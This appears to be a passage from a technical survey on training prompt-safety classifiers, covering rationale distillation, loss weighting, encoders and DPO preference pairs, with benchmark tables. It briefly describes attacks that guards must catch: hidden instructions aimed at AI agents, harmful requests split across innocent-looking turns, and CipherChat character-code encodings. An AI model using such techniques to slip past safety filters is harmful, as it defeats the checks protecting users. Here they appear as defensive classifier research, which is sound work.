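Models that write rationales scored higher than Shieldstral on rules unlike those in its training data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. Nemotron-3.5-Safety, which has 4 billion parameters and also wrote rationales in this test, scored 91.8, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Nemotron is similar in size to Shieldstral and led it by only half a point, so GPT-OSS-Safeguard's lead may owe more to its larger size, or to the fuller rules it received for each category, than to its rationales.

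### Whether data volume explains the difference

Shieldstral had more than 40,000 times as many training examples as AIMS has prompts, which plausibly makes up for the missing intent. A model trained on about 1,400 labels has little chance of working out which part of a long cover story matters, and the intent points to it directly. A dataset with tens of millions of labels contains many near-identical texts with opposite labels, and a model can learn the relevant differences from those.

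The kind of data matters as well as the amount. When Calvi and colleagues trained on only the public data, leaving out the 4.4 million generated texts, F1 on a validation set of unfamiliar rules was 61.1. Adding the generated texts, which make up only 8% of the examples, raised it to 84.4. The same addition slightly lowered F1 on AEGIS 2.0 validation data, from 88.5 to 87.1.

No controlled test settles the question. Calvi and colleagues varied the data and the training method but always used one output token, while Ferrao and colleagues varied the output but not the amount of data. The two projects also used different starting models and benchmarks. A proper test would train one model in both formats on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and see whether the gap closes. Having people write the intents would be expensive, because 100,000 of them at about a minute each would take nearly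 1,700 hours. Intents from a teacher model would be cheaper, but a shrinking gap might then only mean that the teacher's intents were worse.

### Keeping both options in one model

A developer can use different formats for different messages. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes guards from Ant Group, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, that look for threats to AI agents, such as hidden instructions or attempts to steal passwords, rather than for harmful content in general. The guards have two modes. In the slower one, the model writes an analysis and then names the risks it has found. Special markers around the user's text help prevent the model from following instructions inside it.

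In the fast mode, the text passes through the model once and the hidden state of the last token goes to several small classification heads. Each head covers one broad type of risk and has a single hidden layer of 64 units. The team trained the heads after SFT and kept the model itself frozen, so adding a head for a new risk cannot affect the existing ones. A check takes 45 to 57 milliseconds. Going from 5 heads to 50,000 adds only 9 milliseconds, because the slow pass through the model still happens only once.

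The team proposes using the heads on all traffic and the written analysis for flagged cases that need human review. The model then writes rationales only when somebody will read them, but the analysis cannot catch a harmful message that the heads have missed.

The heads do not require a model trained to write analyses. Adding them to a frozen Llama Guard 3 raised F1 on a multilingual test of user messages by 17.6 points, according to a press summary of *SingGuard-NSFA*. Llama Guard 3's hidden states evidently contained useful information about these threats that was not reflected in its labels.

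### Encoders as an alternative

A classifier that doesn't have to write anything can be an encoder, such as ModernBERT, instead of a text generator. The encoder's vector for each word can reflect the words both before and after it, and a head converts the encoder's output into a score. Encoders are usually much smaller than generative guards, but they can't write intents or rationales. With an ordinary fixed head, the developer also can't change the safety rules in the prompt.

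In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared encoders with language-model judges at spotting harmful replies. They fine-tuned two models, with 150 and 400 million parameters, from Ettin, a newer family of ModernBERT-type encoders. The training data came from 563,216 prompt-reply pairs, labelled by a majority vote of seven judges. The test set of 42,899 pairs came from two other benchmarks.

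The smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547 and the larger one 0.449. Both beat Llama Guard 4 (0.385) and Llama Guard 3 (0.309). The two best judges, which were general chat models with detailed instructions, reached 0.767 and 0.706. The larger encoder had a lower F1 than the smaller one because it flagged far more replies. But it missed 15% of the harmful replies, against 42% for the smaller encoder, so it may be the better first filter if a stronger model checks what it flags.

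These scores call for caution because Jeon and colleagues labelled the test prompts but not the replies, so a polite refusal of a harmful request could count as harmful. Yet the published precision and recall imply that only about 5% of the test items counted as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with benchmarks that consist largely of harmful requests. The comparison also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, since the encoders were trained on this project's labels and the Llama Guard models were not.

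The smaller encoder did worst when an attacker split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. It missed 51% of harmful replies on these attacks, while the larger one missed 12%, its lowest rate for any type of attack. Both encoders received only the final question and reply. Despite the larger encoder's result, Jeon and colleagues call attacks spread over several turns a fundamental limitation of encoders, but a generative classifier given the same input would also lack the earlier questions.

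### What the speed figures measure

Ferrao and colleagues timed their classifiers and several published guard models on a single GPU. LE-DPO (label-error DPO) is their variant of DPO in which the rejected answer in each pair leads to the wrong label. The F1 scores are averages over the five prompt benchmarks.

| Classifier | Milliseconds per prompt | Tokens written | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 4.66 | 18 | 0.791 |
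| Llama-3.1-8B, LE-DPO | 5.52 | 26 | 0.812 |
| WildGuard 7B | 6.46 | 23 | 0.804 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7.44 | 4 | 0.691 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 8.20 | 70 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 25.28 | 194 | 0.836 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 53.19 | 1 | 0.709 |

Output length explains much of the difference in speed between models of similar size. WildGuard always writes three fields, two of which concern the reply and are useless when there is only a prompt to check. Nemotron has half as many parameters as the LE-DPO model but takes longer because it writes nearly three times as many tokens. Size still matters, since ShieldGemma is the slowest model even though it writes only one token. The differences in the F1 column reflect training as well as output format, and they do not show whether rationales still help when an application can tolerate very few false positives.

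Ferrao and colleagues submitted all the benchmarks in one large batch and reported the time per prompt. Because the processor works on many prompts at once, these times measure throughput, about 215 prompts per second for the SFT model and 40 for the GRPO model, rather than the delay a user would notice. A single request has to wait for its tokens to be generated one after another. If each token took 10 milliseconds, 18 tokens would take 0.18 seconds and 194 tokens would take nearly two seconds.

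Jeon and colleagues found that the smaller encoder took a median of 15.7 milliseconds per item when it processed one item at a time, and 3.6 milliseconds per item in batches of eight. At the throughput they measured, however, a whole batch took about 33 milliseconds, so each result took longer to arrive.

Figures from different projects are even harder to compare. Llama Guard 4 took 7.44 milliseconds per prompt in one set of measurements and more than 700 in the other. Jeon and colleagues, who measured the slower time, used older processors and gained little throughput from batching. They found that the smaller encoder handles 187 times as many items per second as Llama Guard 4, but its advantage over a well-tuned installation is probably smaller. Before choosing a format, a developer should time single requests on the intended hardware under realistic load, including the slowest 1%, and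 measure throughput separately to estimate the cost.

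## Supervised fine-tuning and distillation from a teacher

Once the labels and output format are settled, a developer can train the classifier with SFT. When a teacher model generates some or all of the target text, the training is a form of distillation.

### The loss and the label's share of it

SFT measures error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the target is only the label y*, the loss for prompt x is

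L = −log P(y* | x).

The loss is 0.22 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 when it gives it 0.2. If a rationale with tokens r_1 to r_n comes before the label, each token adds its own term, and training software usually averages them:

L = −[Σ log P(r_t | x, r_1 … r_(t−1)) + log P(y* | x, r)] / (n + 1).

This average weights every token equally, so the label's share shrinks as the rationale gets longer. The table counts the label as one token.

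| Target | Tokens | Label's share |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 100% |
| One-sentence rationale and label | 16 | 6.3% |
| Intent and label | 18 | 5.6% |
| Medium rationale and label | 150 | 0.7% |
| Long rationale and label | 301 | 0.3% |

The distilled classifiers of Ferrao and colleagues write about 145 tokens, close to the fourth row. If the rationale tokens in that row have an average loss of 0.5, the label accounts for about 2% of the loss even when the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.2. Once the model has learned to end its rationale with a verdict, the label is easy to predict and accounts for almost none of the loss. The model can keep lowering its loss by writing more like the teacher without classifying any better, so it is safer to choose a checkpoint by its F1 on validation data than by its loss.

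A developer can multiply the label's term in the loss by a weight. A weight of 30 would raise the label's share in the 150-token target from 0.7% to 17%. Neither Ferrao and colleagues nor *Safety Through Reasoning* reports trying this, and the model might learn the rationale poorly if the weight is too large. Shorter rationales also raise the label's share. Mixing in examples whose target is only the label does too, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how the software averages the loss. In a batch of 16 label-only targets and 16 targets of 150 tokens, labels make up 1.3% of the total if the software averages over all tokens in the batch, and 50% if it averages within each example first.

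### Copying a teacher's labels or probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher labels each prompt safe or harmful, and the student trains on these hard labels as it would on human labels. Hard labels leave out the teacher's confidence, so a prompt gets the same "harmful" label whether the teacher assigns that label a probability of 51% or 99%.

Distillation from probabilities keeps that information. Lee and colleagues give a loss for a student that outputs a probability of harm q, where the teacher's probability is p and the dataset's label c is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe:

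L = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

BCE(c, q) = −[c log q + (1 − c) log(1 − q)]

The KL divergence is zero when the student's probability q equals the teacher's probability p, the binary cross-entropy (BCE) is zero when the student is certain of the dataset's label c, and λ sets the balance between them. For a single example, the total loss is lowest when q = (1 − λ)p + λc. Suppose the teacher gives the crime novelist's request for a fake bank message a 0.7 probability of being harmful, and the annotator marked it harmful. With λ at 0.5, the value Lee and colleagues used, the loss is lowest when the student outputs 0.85.

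They also varied the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's logits before they become probabilities. A high temperature moves the probabilities towards 0.5, and a temperature of zero turns them into hard labels. Zero worked best, so they used hard labels in all their experiments, even though the loss allows soft ones. With hard labels, the same formula gives a target of 0.5 when the teacher and the dataset disagree about an example, which in effect trains the student to be uncertain about it.

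One possible reason for the result is that a soft label adds little when there are only two classes. The teacher's probabilities then show only how confident it is, and that confidence may be unreliable. In a task with many classes, they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. But only one teacher was tested, and another might have given more useful probabilities.

The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters, and the teacher was Llama Guard 3. The scores below are means over OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat, HarmBench and the WildGuardMix test set. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all cut-offs.

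| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student, WildGuardMix only | 435 million | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, with synthetic prompts | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Smallest student, with synthetic prompts | 71 million | 0.644 | 0.759 |

The 435-million-parameter student needed 12% of the teacher's memory and a quarter of its time per token. The student had a higher average, but it had trained on WildGuardMix, which also supplied one of the four tests. The teacher scored higher on OpenAI Moderation (0.806 against 0.724) and HarmBench (0.855 against 0.833). The synthetic prompts raised AUPRC by 0.040 but F1 by only 0.008, so they improved the ranking of prompts by risk more than decisions at a single cut-off.

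A small student is also quick to update. At first, neither the student nor the teacher could detect CipherChat attacks, which hide harmful text as character codes. Lee and colleagues trained both for 200 more steps on 25 such examples mixed with WildGuardMix data. The student's AUPRC on these attacks rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9, and it stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. The teacher took about twice as long to train and still performed poorly. With so few examples, the result is weak evidence about other encodings.

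### Copying a teacher's rationales

The third kind of distillation trains the student on text that explains the label. With the crime novelist's request, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the teacher the prompt, the safety rules and the correct label, "harmful".
2. The teacher writes a rationale that ends in that label. Ferrao and colleagues told their teachers that expert annotators had chosen the label, that the final label should match it, and that the rationale must not reveal that they had been given it.
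3. The developer filters the rationales. For *Safety Through Reasoning*, the team read 100 of them to find the common faults, wrote filters for those faults, and had the teacher redo the rationales that failed. Ferrao and colleagues deleted the hidden reasoning that some teachers produce first, and kept only the short structured account.
4. The student receives the prompt and the safety rules without the label, and trains to reproduce the rationale followed by the label.

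The label was fixed before the teacher wrote its rationale, so the rationale is a justification after the fact. Given the label "safe", the same teacher would have written that the novel explains the request. A wrong label therefore produces a fluent argument for the wrong answer, and a filter that looks for repetition or leaked labels will not remove it. AIMS may even contain both arguments for one prompt, because all 225 prompts that several students labelled went into the training split, and where those students disagreed, the teacher had to justify each label.

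Ferrao and colleagues warn against reading these rationales as a record of how the teacher reasons. The rationales can still be good training material, but each one ends at the label supplied in advance, so the student gets no examples of a mistaken argument being corrected.

A developer can instead withhold the label, have the teacher classify each prompt, and keep only the rationales that lead to the correct label. These rationales at least support the teacher's own classification. However, this filter removes the prompts the teacher gets wrong, which are often the most useful for training the student.

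### Whether an intent improves the rationale

Ferrao and colleagues tested rationale distillation on AIMS with four teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-32B) and three students (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B). They tested each of the 12 pairs under three conditions. In the first, the student learned a rationale and a label. In the second, the student also learned an intent that the teacher had inferred from the prompt. In the third, both teacher and student received a human-written intent. The teacher received the correct label in all three conditions. With four learning rates for each combination, the grid took 144 training runs.

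A condition with intents gave the best F1 in 9 of the 12 pairs, and 6 of those 9 wins went to the condition with human intents. These counts are weak evidence for intent supervision, though Ferrao and colleagues take them as support. Two of the three conditions include an intent, so if all three were equally good, an intent condition would still win 8 of 12 pairs on average. It would win 9 or more about 39% of the time if the pairs were independent. Six wins for human intents is also unremarkable, since chance would give four. The size of the differences could strengthen the case.

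The best student on validation data was Gemma-3-12B, trained with human intents and GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. It reached a mean F1 of 0.822 on the five prompt benchmarks. The table compares it with the same model before training and after SFT on human intents and labels without a rationale.

| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT on intents and labels | Distilled with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
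| XSTest | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.936 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.805 |
| ToxicChat | 0.644 | 0.727 | 0.702 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.792 |
| Mean | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.822 |

SFT without a rationale raised the ToxicChat score a great deal but lowered three others, so the mean barely changed. Adding the rationale reversed the losses on XSTest and OpenAI Moderation but lost some of the gain on ToxicChat. It also raised the time per prompt from 12.7 to 33.0 milliseconds. Llama-3.1-8B gained more, from 0.792 after plain SFT to 0.820 after distillation, and took 20.2 milliseconds. The smaller student is probably the better choice for most applications.

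### How long the rationales should be, and how many a student needs

*Safety Through Reasoning* holds the student and the data fixed and varies the rationales. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They tested the student on standard prompt and reply benchmarks, and on two benchmarks with unfamiliar safety rules, such as a ban on giving tax advice. The scores are mean F1 on the harmful class.

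| Training | Standard benchmarks | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full rationales | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full rationales, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| One-sentence rationales | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Both formats, answering directly | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both formats, writing a rationale | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Full rationales, then difficult examples | 0.848 | 0.875 |

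On standard benchmarks, training on rationales as well as labels raised F1 by only 0.009 over training on labels alone. For prompts, the whole gain came from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, where F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793. The gain on unfamiliar rules was larger, probably because a model that has learned to compare a prompt with written rules can do the same with new ones. Adding 1,080 dialogues about whether a user stays within the permitted topics raised F1 on unfamiliar rules further, from 0.871 to 0.893.

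The original rationales were about 15 sentences, or 300 tokens, long. The teacher condensed them to various lengths, and a student trained on single sentences of about 15 tokens did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained on full rationales, but lost most of the advantage on unfamiliar rules. Compared with a bare label, each check was 171% slower with full rationales and 35% slower with single sentences. An application with fixed safety rules therefore has little reason to use long rationales.

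To see how many examples a student needs, the team trained on random subsets, four of each size. Mean F1 was 0.746 with 500 examples, 0.780 with 1,000, 0.828 with 2,500 and 0.840 with 5,000, which matches the full dataset. The students trained on 500 examples did worse than the untrained model. The team made five passes over each subset, so students trained on the smaller ones also got far fewer updates. When the team trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, which gives as many updates as five passes over 5,000, F1 reached 0.828. Much of the lower F1 with small subsets therefore came from too few updates rather than too few examples.

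The team concludes that classifiers trained on rationales need much less data than those trained on labels, but their comparison is incomplete because they report no label-only model trained on the small subsets. A student trained on 5,000 rationales scored higher than one trained on the full set of labels (0.842 against 0.832), but a student trained on 5,000 labels might have scored nearly as well.

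The most practical result came from training a model on both formats. Half the examples had a rationale and half had only the label, and a marker at the start of the input indicated which format to use. This model scored 0.847 when it answered directly, compared with 0.832 for the model trained only on labels, and took no longer to run. The gain was smaller with Gemma-3-4B as the student, from 0.807 to 0.816. Both results fit what Wadhwa and colleagues found, that a student can benefit from training on rationales even if it does not write one before answering. On unfamiliar rules, the dual-format Llama model still did better when it wrote the rationale.

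The team also searched the training data for difficult examples. A trained student classified every example four times and got 85% of them right every time. The team counted an example as difficult if the student got it right two or three times. This rule leaves out examples the student nearly always got wrong, since many of those may be mislabeled. A second round of SFT on the original data plus extra copies of the difficult examples raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.848. This gain of 0.007 could easily be noise, since F1 had a standard deviation of 0.005 across the four random subsets of 5,000 examples.

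### Choosing a teacher

A very small student may not be able to follow the strongest teacher available. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had several teachers write safety reasoning for 10,000 harmful requests and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately on each teacher's output. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones, but only down to a certain size. A 7-billion-parameter teacher sometimes answered the harmful requests, and its students did badly even after a filter removed those answers. Shi and colleagues chose a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

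Their explanation is that a 1.5-billion-parameter student cannot reproduce the more complex reasoning of a much stronger model. That is plausible, but the students were chat models learning to refuse harmful requests, not classifiers. The test also used just 250 prompts. If a student complied with 10% of them, the margin of error would be almost four percentage points, which could change the ranking of teachers of similar quality.

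Among the AIMS students, the best one had a 120-billion-parameter teacher, but with 12 billion parameters of its own it was eight times the size of the student in Shi and colleagues. A closer case is Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1*, a company's report on its own classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. According to its appendix, another 120-billion-parameter model wrote the rationales, although the main text credits Nemotron-Guard-8B. The classifier learns to write a rationale before the label, but leaves it out in deployment. Prem gives these scores, where macro F1 is the average of the F1 for each class:

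| Training step added | Macro F1 on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5 |
| SFT on labels | 85.0 |
| Rationales | 88.6 |
| 1,200 examples with ambiguous words such as "shoot" | 89.3 |
| Averaging the weights of the three best checkpoints | 89.2 |

If the figures are correct, even a very large teacher can help a tiny student, perhaps because these rationales are only a few short sentences. Prem also says that averaging checkpoints, which had no effect on the benchmark, improved results on production traffic by 5.1 points relative to Nemotron-Guard-8B. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the traffic is private. Until there is a proper comparison of teachers for classifiers, it is worth generating a few thousand rationales with two or three teachers and training a student on each set.

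### What imitation fails to teach

Ferrao and colleagues examined the errors of a Llama-3.1-8B model they had trained with SFT on human intents and labels. On AIMS validation data and WildGuardTest, which contain many disguised requests, 64% and 69% of the errors were harmful prompts labelled safe. On ToxicChat, which comes from ordinary users, 52% of the errors were safe prompts labelled harmful.

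When the model misses a harmful prompt, the intent it generates often repeats the prompt's cover story. It keeps words such as "fictional", "educational" or "researcher" and leaves out the harmful request they disguise. For example, one AIMS prompt uses creative-writing research as a pretext for requesting an erotic story about a cosmic dance. The human annotator described a sensual and explicit story between two fantasy beings, while the model described "a story about a cosmic dance between two characters, with sensual details" and labelled the prompt safe.

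The loss helps explain this. The two descriptions share several words, and very few of the words that differ, such as "explicit", decide the label. Cross-entropy gives "explicit" no more weight than "story" or "two". A model that copies phrases from the prompt will match much of a typical human intent, so it gets a low loss even when it misses the words that decide the label.

In the false alarms, the model often describes the intent correctly but assigns the wrong label. For "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?", it wrote a fair description of the question and still output "harmful". SFT does not force the model to base the label on the intent it wrote rather than on the wording of the prompt. If "illegal" appears mostly in harmful training prompts, the model can use that word alone to predict the label. The intent before the label is also always human-written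 during training, so the model never practises labelling after an intent of its own, which may be poor.

Heavy SFT could also make a classifier steadily more cautious. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label is right, from 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.010 at 0.99, so training keeps strengthening whatever makes the model confident, including its response to alarming words. The evidence is thin. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, training Gemma-3-4B on labels alone raised its F1 on the WildGuardMix test from 0.830 to 0.883 but lowered it on OpenAI Moderation from 0.713 to 0.657 and on ToxicChat from 0.718 to 0.672. The drops could reflect more false alarms or more missed harm, since F1 does not separate the two. The student trained for 50 passes on 500 rationales showed no such drop, scoring 0.786 and 0.732 on the same two benchmarks. A developer can check for growing caution by saving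 the model after each pass and measuring its false positive rate on XSTest's safe prompts.

DPO and GRPO, which also learn from wrong answers, corrected many of these errors. On each of the three datasets, at least one classifier that Ferrao and colleagues trained with these methods correctly labeled roughly two-thirds or more of the prompts that the SFT model had misclassified.

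## DPO: building preference pairs from the classifier's own errors

Developers usually run SFT first, sample outputs from the resulting model, and turn its errors into preference pairs, because DPO is most effective when it trains on mistakes the classifier would actually make.

### The loss

For a prompt x with a chosen (better) answer c and a rejected (worse) answer r, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)) − log(π(r | x) / π_ref(r | x))]).

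Here π(c | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole chosen answer, the product of its token probabilities. π_ref is the same probability under the reference policy, normally the frozen SFT model. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since DPO began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how soon the loss flattens out; with a large β, it flattens after a small change from the reference policy.

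Before the first update, both logarithms are zero, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.3, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference is 5 and the loss falls to 0.20.

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long answers can produce large differences and generally need a smaller β. Ferrao and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for answers of about 20 tokens, and 0.3 worked best. Liu and colleagues used 0.01 for GuardReasoner, whose outputs average about 260 tokens.

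### What changes when the answer is only a label

DPO is very close to SFT for a classifier that outputs only one of two labels. The following derivation is not from a published source.

Let p be the probability of the correct label, so that the wrong label has probability 1 − p, and let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of the correct label. Since p = σ(z), the SFT loss is

−log p = −log σ(z).

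In DPO, the chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is the wrong one. The difference in the brackets is log(p / p_ref) − log((1 − p) / (1 − p_ref)), which rearranges to z − z_ref, where z_ref is the log-odds under the reference policy. The DPO loss is therefore

−log σ(β(z − z_ref)).

Both losses fall as z rises, so both push the model towards the correct label, but with different strength. The slope of the SFT loss has size 1 − p. The slope of the DPO loss has size β times a weight, σ(−β(z − z_ref)), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. The table tracks a prompt that the SFT model gets wrong, with z_ref = −2 and β = 0.3.

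| Probability of the correct label | z | SFT slope | DPO weight | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.106 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.069 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| 0.9996 | 7.8 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The SFT slope drops to 0.05 when the probability of the correct label reaches 0.95, but the DPO weight doesn't drop that low until the probability is about 0.9996 (z ≈ 7.8). At that point the DPO gradient is still more than 35 times as large as the SFT gradient. A classifier trained with DPO for long enough will probably be overconfident, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument about DPO in general.

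The rejected label also adds no information, because with two labels, ruling out one is the same as supporting the other. DPO on bare labels should therefore bring little or no improvement over SFT. The one direct test, in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025), fits this. They sorted Indian social media posts into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,156 posts, then ran DPO on 790 others, with the human label as the chosen answer and the most likely wrong class as the rejected one. The average F1 over the three classes fell from 69.5 to 68.4. With 987 test posts, a drop of that size could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. They conclude that DPO offers nothing beyond SFT for text classification. That is too broad, because when the answer also contains an intent or a rationale, the rejected answer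 shows the model a specific misreading of the prompt, which a correct label alone cannot do.

### Pairs from prompts with mixed outcomes

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner's pairs from complete rationales. After SFT, they sampled several outputs for each training item at temperature 1.0 and kept the items whose outputs included both correct and incorrect labels. For each item, they picked a correct output at random as the chosen answer and an incorrect output as the rejected answer.

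They also gave harder items more weight. An item's weight is

α = 1 + Norm(k_incorrect − k_correct, γ),

where the two k values count the incorrect and correct outputs, and Norm rescales their difference to lie between −γ and γ. With γ at 0.2, weights run from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest items count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest.

To find more errors, they trained three further models on different parts of the data and added the mixed-outcome items from those models. This produced 14,000 to 23,000 pairs from about 127,000 training items, depending on classifier size. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, first averaged over three tasks (classifying prompts, classifying replies and detecting refusals) and then for classifying prompts alone.

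| Parameters | Average, SFT | Average, DPO on own outputs | Average, DPO on four models' outputs | Prompts, SFT | Prompts, DPO on four models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| 3 billion | 81.9 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| 8 billion | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

DPO raised the average by 0.7 to 1.0 points at every size, and outputs from the additional models accounted for at least about half of the gain. The smallest model got worse at classifying prompts, and its average rose mainly because it got better at detecting refusals. A developer who needs a tiny prompt classifier would have been better off stopping after SFT.

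It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from contrasting right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues added the SFT loss to the DPO loss with a weight of 2, so the model also got more supervised training. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, extra SFT on difficult examples gained 0.7 points without any rejected answers. The benchmarks differ, but the gains are similar enough that extra SFT on the same items would be a useful control. For the largest model, DPO took only 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 25.2 for SFT, not counting the time to sample outputs.

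A more recent recipe treats items differently depending on how often the model fails. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, sampled three outputs per item from a 4-billion-parameter classifier:

- If all three labels were correct, they left the item out of further training.
- If all three were wrong, they used the item for more SFT, because the model had produced no correct output for DPO to choose.
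- If one or two were correct, they built DPO pairs from the correct and incorrect outputs.

Three samples sort prompts only roughly. If a model classifies a prompt correctly 20% of the time, all three samples will be wrong in 51% of cases, and the prompt will go to SFT even though a few more samples would probably have produced a pair. The finished classifier averaged an F1 of 0.886 on ten prompt benchmarks, compared with 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. These scores reflect the whole recipe, including more than 800,000 training items, so they don't measure DPO's effect separately.

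### Pairs from misread intents

With AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues could use the human intent and label as the chosen answer even when the model never got the prompt right. They built the rejected answers in four steps:

1. They sampled ten answers per prompt from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.8.
2. They kept the ten intents and threw away the labels.
3. They gave the model the prompt with each intent already filled in, and took its most probable label (a temperature of 0).
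4. They compared the intent and the new label with the human annotation.

Generating the label again at temperature 0 prevents good intents from becoming rejected answers because of an unlucky sample. Suppose the model writes a good intent and then gives the correct label a probability of 70%. At a temperature of 0.8, about one sample in four would have the wrong label, and DPO would make the good intent less probable along with the wrong label. At temperature 0, the label is always correct for this intent. Higher sampling temperatures produced more pairs and more varied intents, but at 1.2 many outputs no longer contained a readable label.

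For the crime novelist's request, label-error DPO (LE-DPO) might reject the intent "The user wants help with a scene about a bank scam" because it leads to the wrong label, "safe". Intent-faithfulness DPO (IF-DPO) rejects intents that lead to the correct label but misrepresent the request, such as "The user wants to make fun of banks", followed by "harmful". IF-DPO relies on the judge model, and a human expert often disagreed with that model's rejections.

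For each method, Ferrao and colleagues sampled ten pools of candidate answers and trained one model on the pairs from each pool. They then chose the model with the best F1 on validation data from ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0. All models in the table start from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Benchmark | SFT | LE-DPO, chosen run | IF-DPO, chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.851 |
| XSTest | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.909 |
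| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.814 |
| ToxicChat | 0.664 | 0.733 | 0.708 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Mean | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Mean over all ten runs | – | 0.795 ± 0.010 | 0.786 ± 0.013 |

The best of ten LE-DPO runs beats SFT by 0.020, but the average run beats it by only 0.003, so about 85% of the 0.020 gain comes from choosing the best run. With a standard deviation of 0.010 across runs, the average gain is indistinguishable from zero. The average IF-DPO run is worse than SFT.

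Choosing a run on validation data is legitimate, and it evidently worked. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution, the best should be about 0.810 for LE-DPO and 0.806 for IF-DPO, so the chosen runs were at or near the top. But most of the gain is on ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0, the two benchmarks that share a source with the validation data. The chosen LE-DPO run gained an average of 0.045 on those two and 0.004 on the other three. On XSTest, which is meant to catch over-flagging, it lost 0.024. A developer who copies this method should choose the run using data that resembles the application's traffic.

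The comparison also favours DPO because the SFT model was chosen from fewer runs. Ferrao and colleagues tried six learning rates for SFT, whereas for each DPO method they did a small search over settings and then ten runs. A fairer baseline would be the best of ten SFT runs with different random seeds, chosen in the same way.

Using both kinds of rejected answer did not help. Mixing LE-DPO and IF-DPO pairs in one training set gave a mean F1 of 0.794, and training on LE-DPO pairs and then IF-DPO pairs gave 0.804. Both figures are for selected runs, so 0.794 is a poor result, which Ferrao and colleagues do not explain.

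IF-DPO may make the classifier more likely to get the label wrong when it misreads a prompt. A rejected answer in IF-DPO consists of a bad intent and the correct label, and DPO lowers the probability of the two together. It can do this partly by making the correct label less likely after a bad intent. LE-DPO does not have this problem, because its rejected answers end in the wrong label. Leaving the label out of the loss for IF-DPO's rejected answers would remove the effect and would be easy to test.

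DPO changed how the classifier interpreted some disguised prompts. The SFT model took the request for a ricin-like poison at face value, but LE-DPO described it as a request for "a substance that is similar to ricin, which is a highly toxic substance" and labelled it harmful. Across AIMS validation data, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, the two DPO methods corrected 51 of the SFT model's errors that GRPO did not, many of them on prompts with cover stories. This count excludes new errors that the DPO methods introduced. On WildGuardTest, where cover stories are common, LE-DPO had the same F1 as SFT.

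### Finding enough errors and checking the labels

A good SFT model may make too few mistakes to learn from. The classifier in *Safety Through Reasoning* got 85% of prompts right every time. At that rate, a dataset of 1,000 prompts would leave at most 150 for building pairs. The paper lists not having tried DPO on the remaining examples as a limitation.

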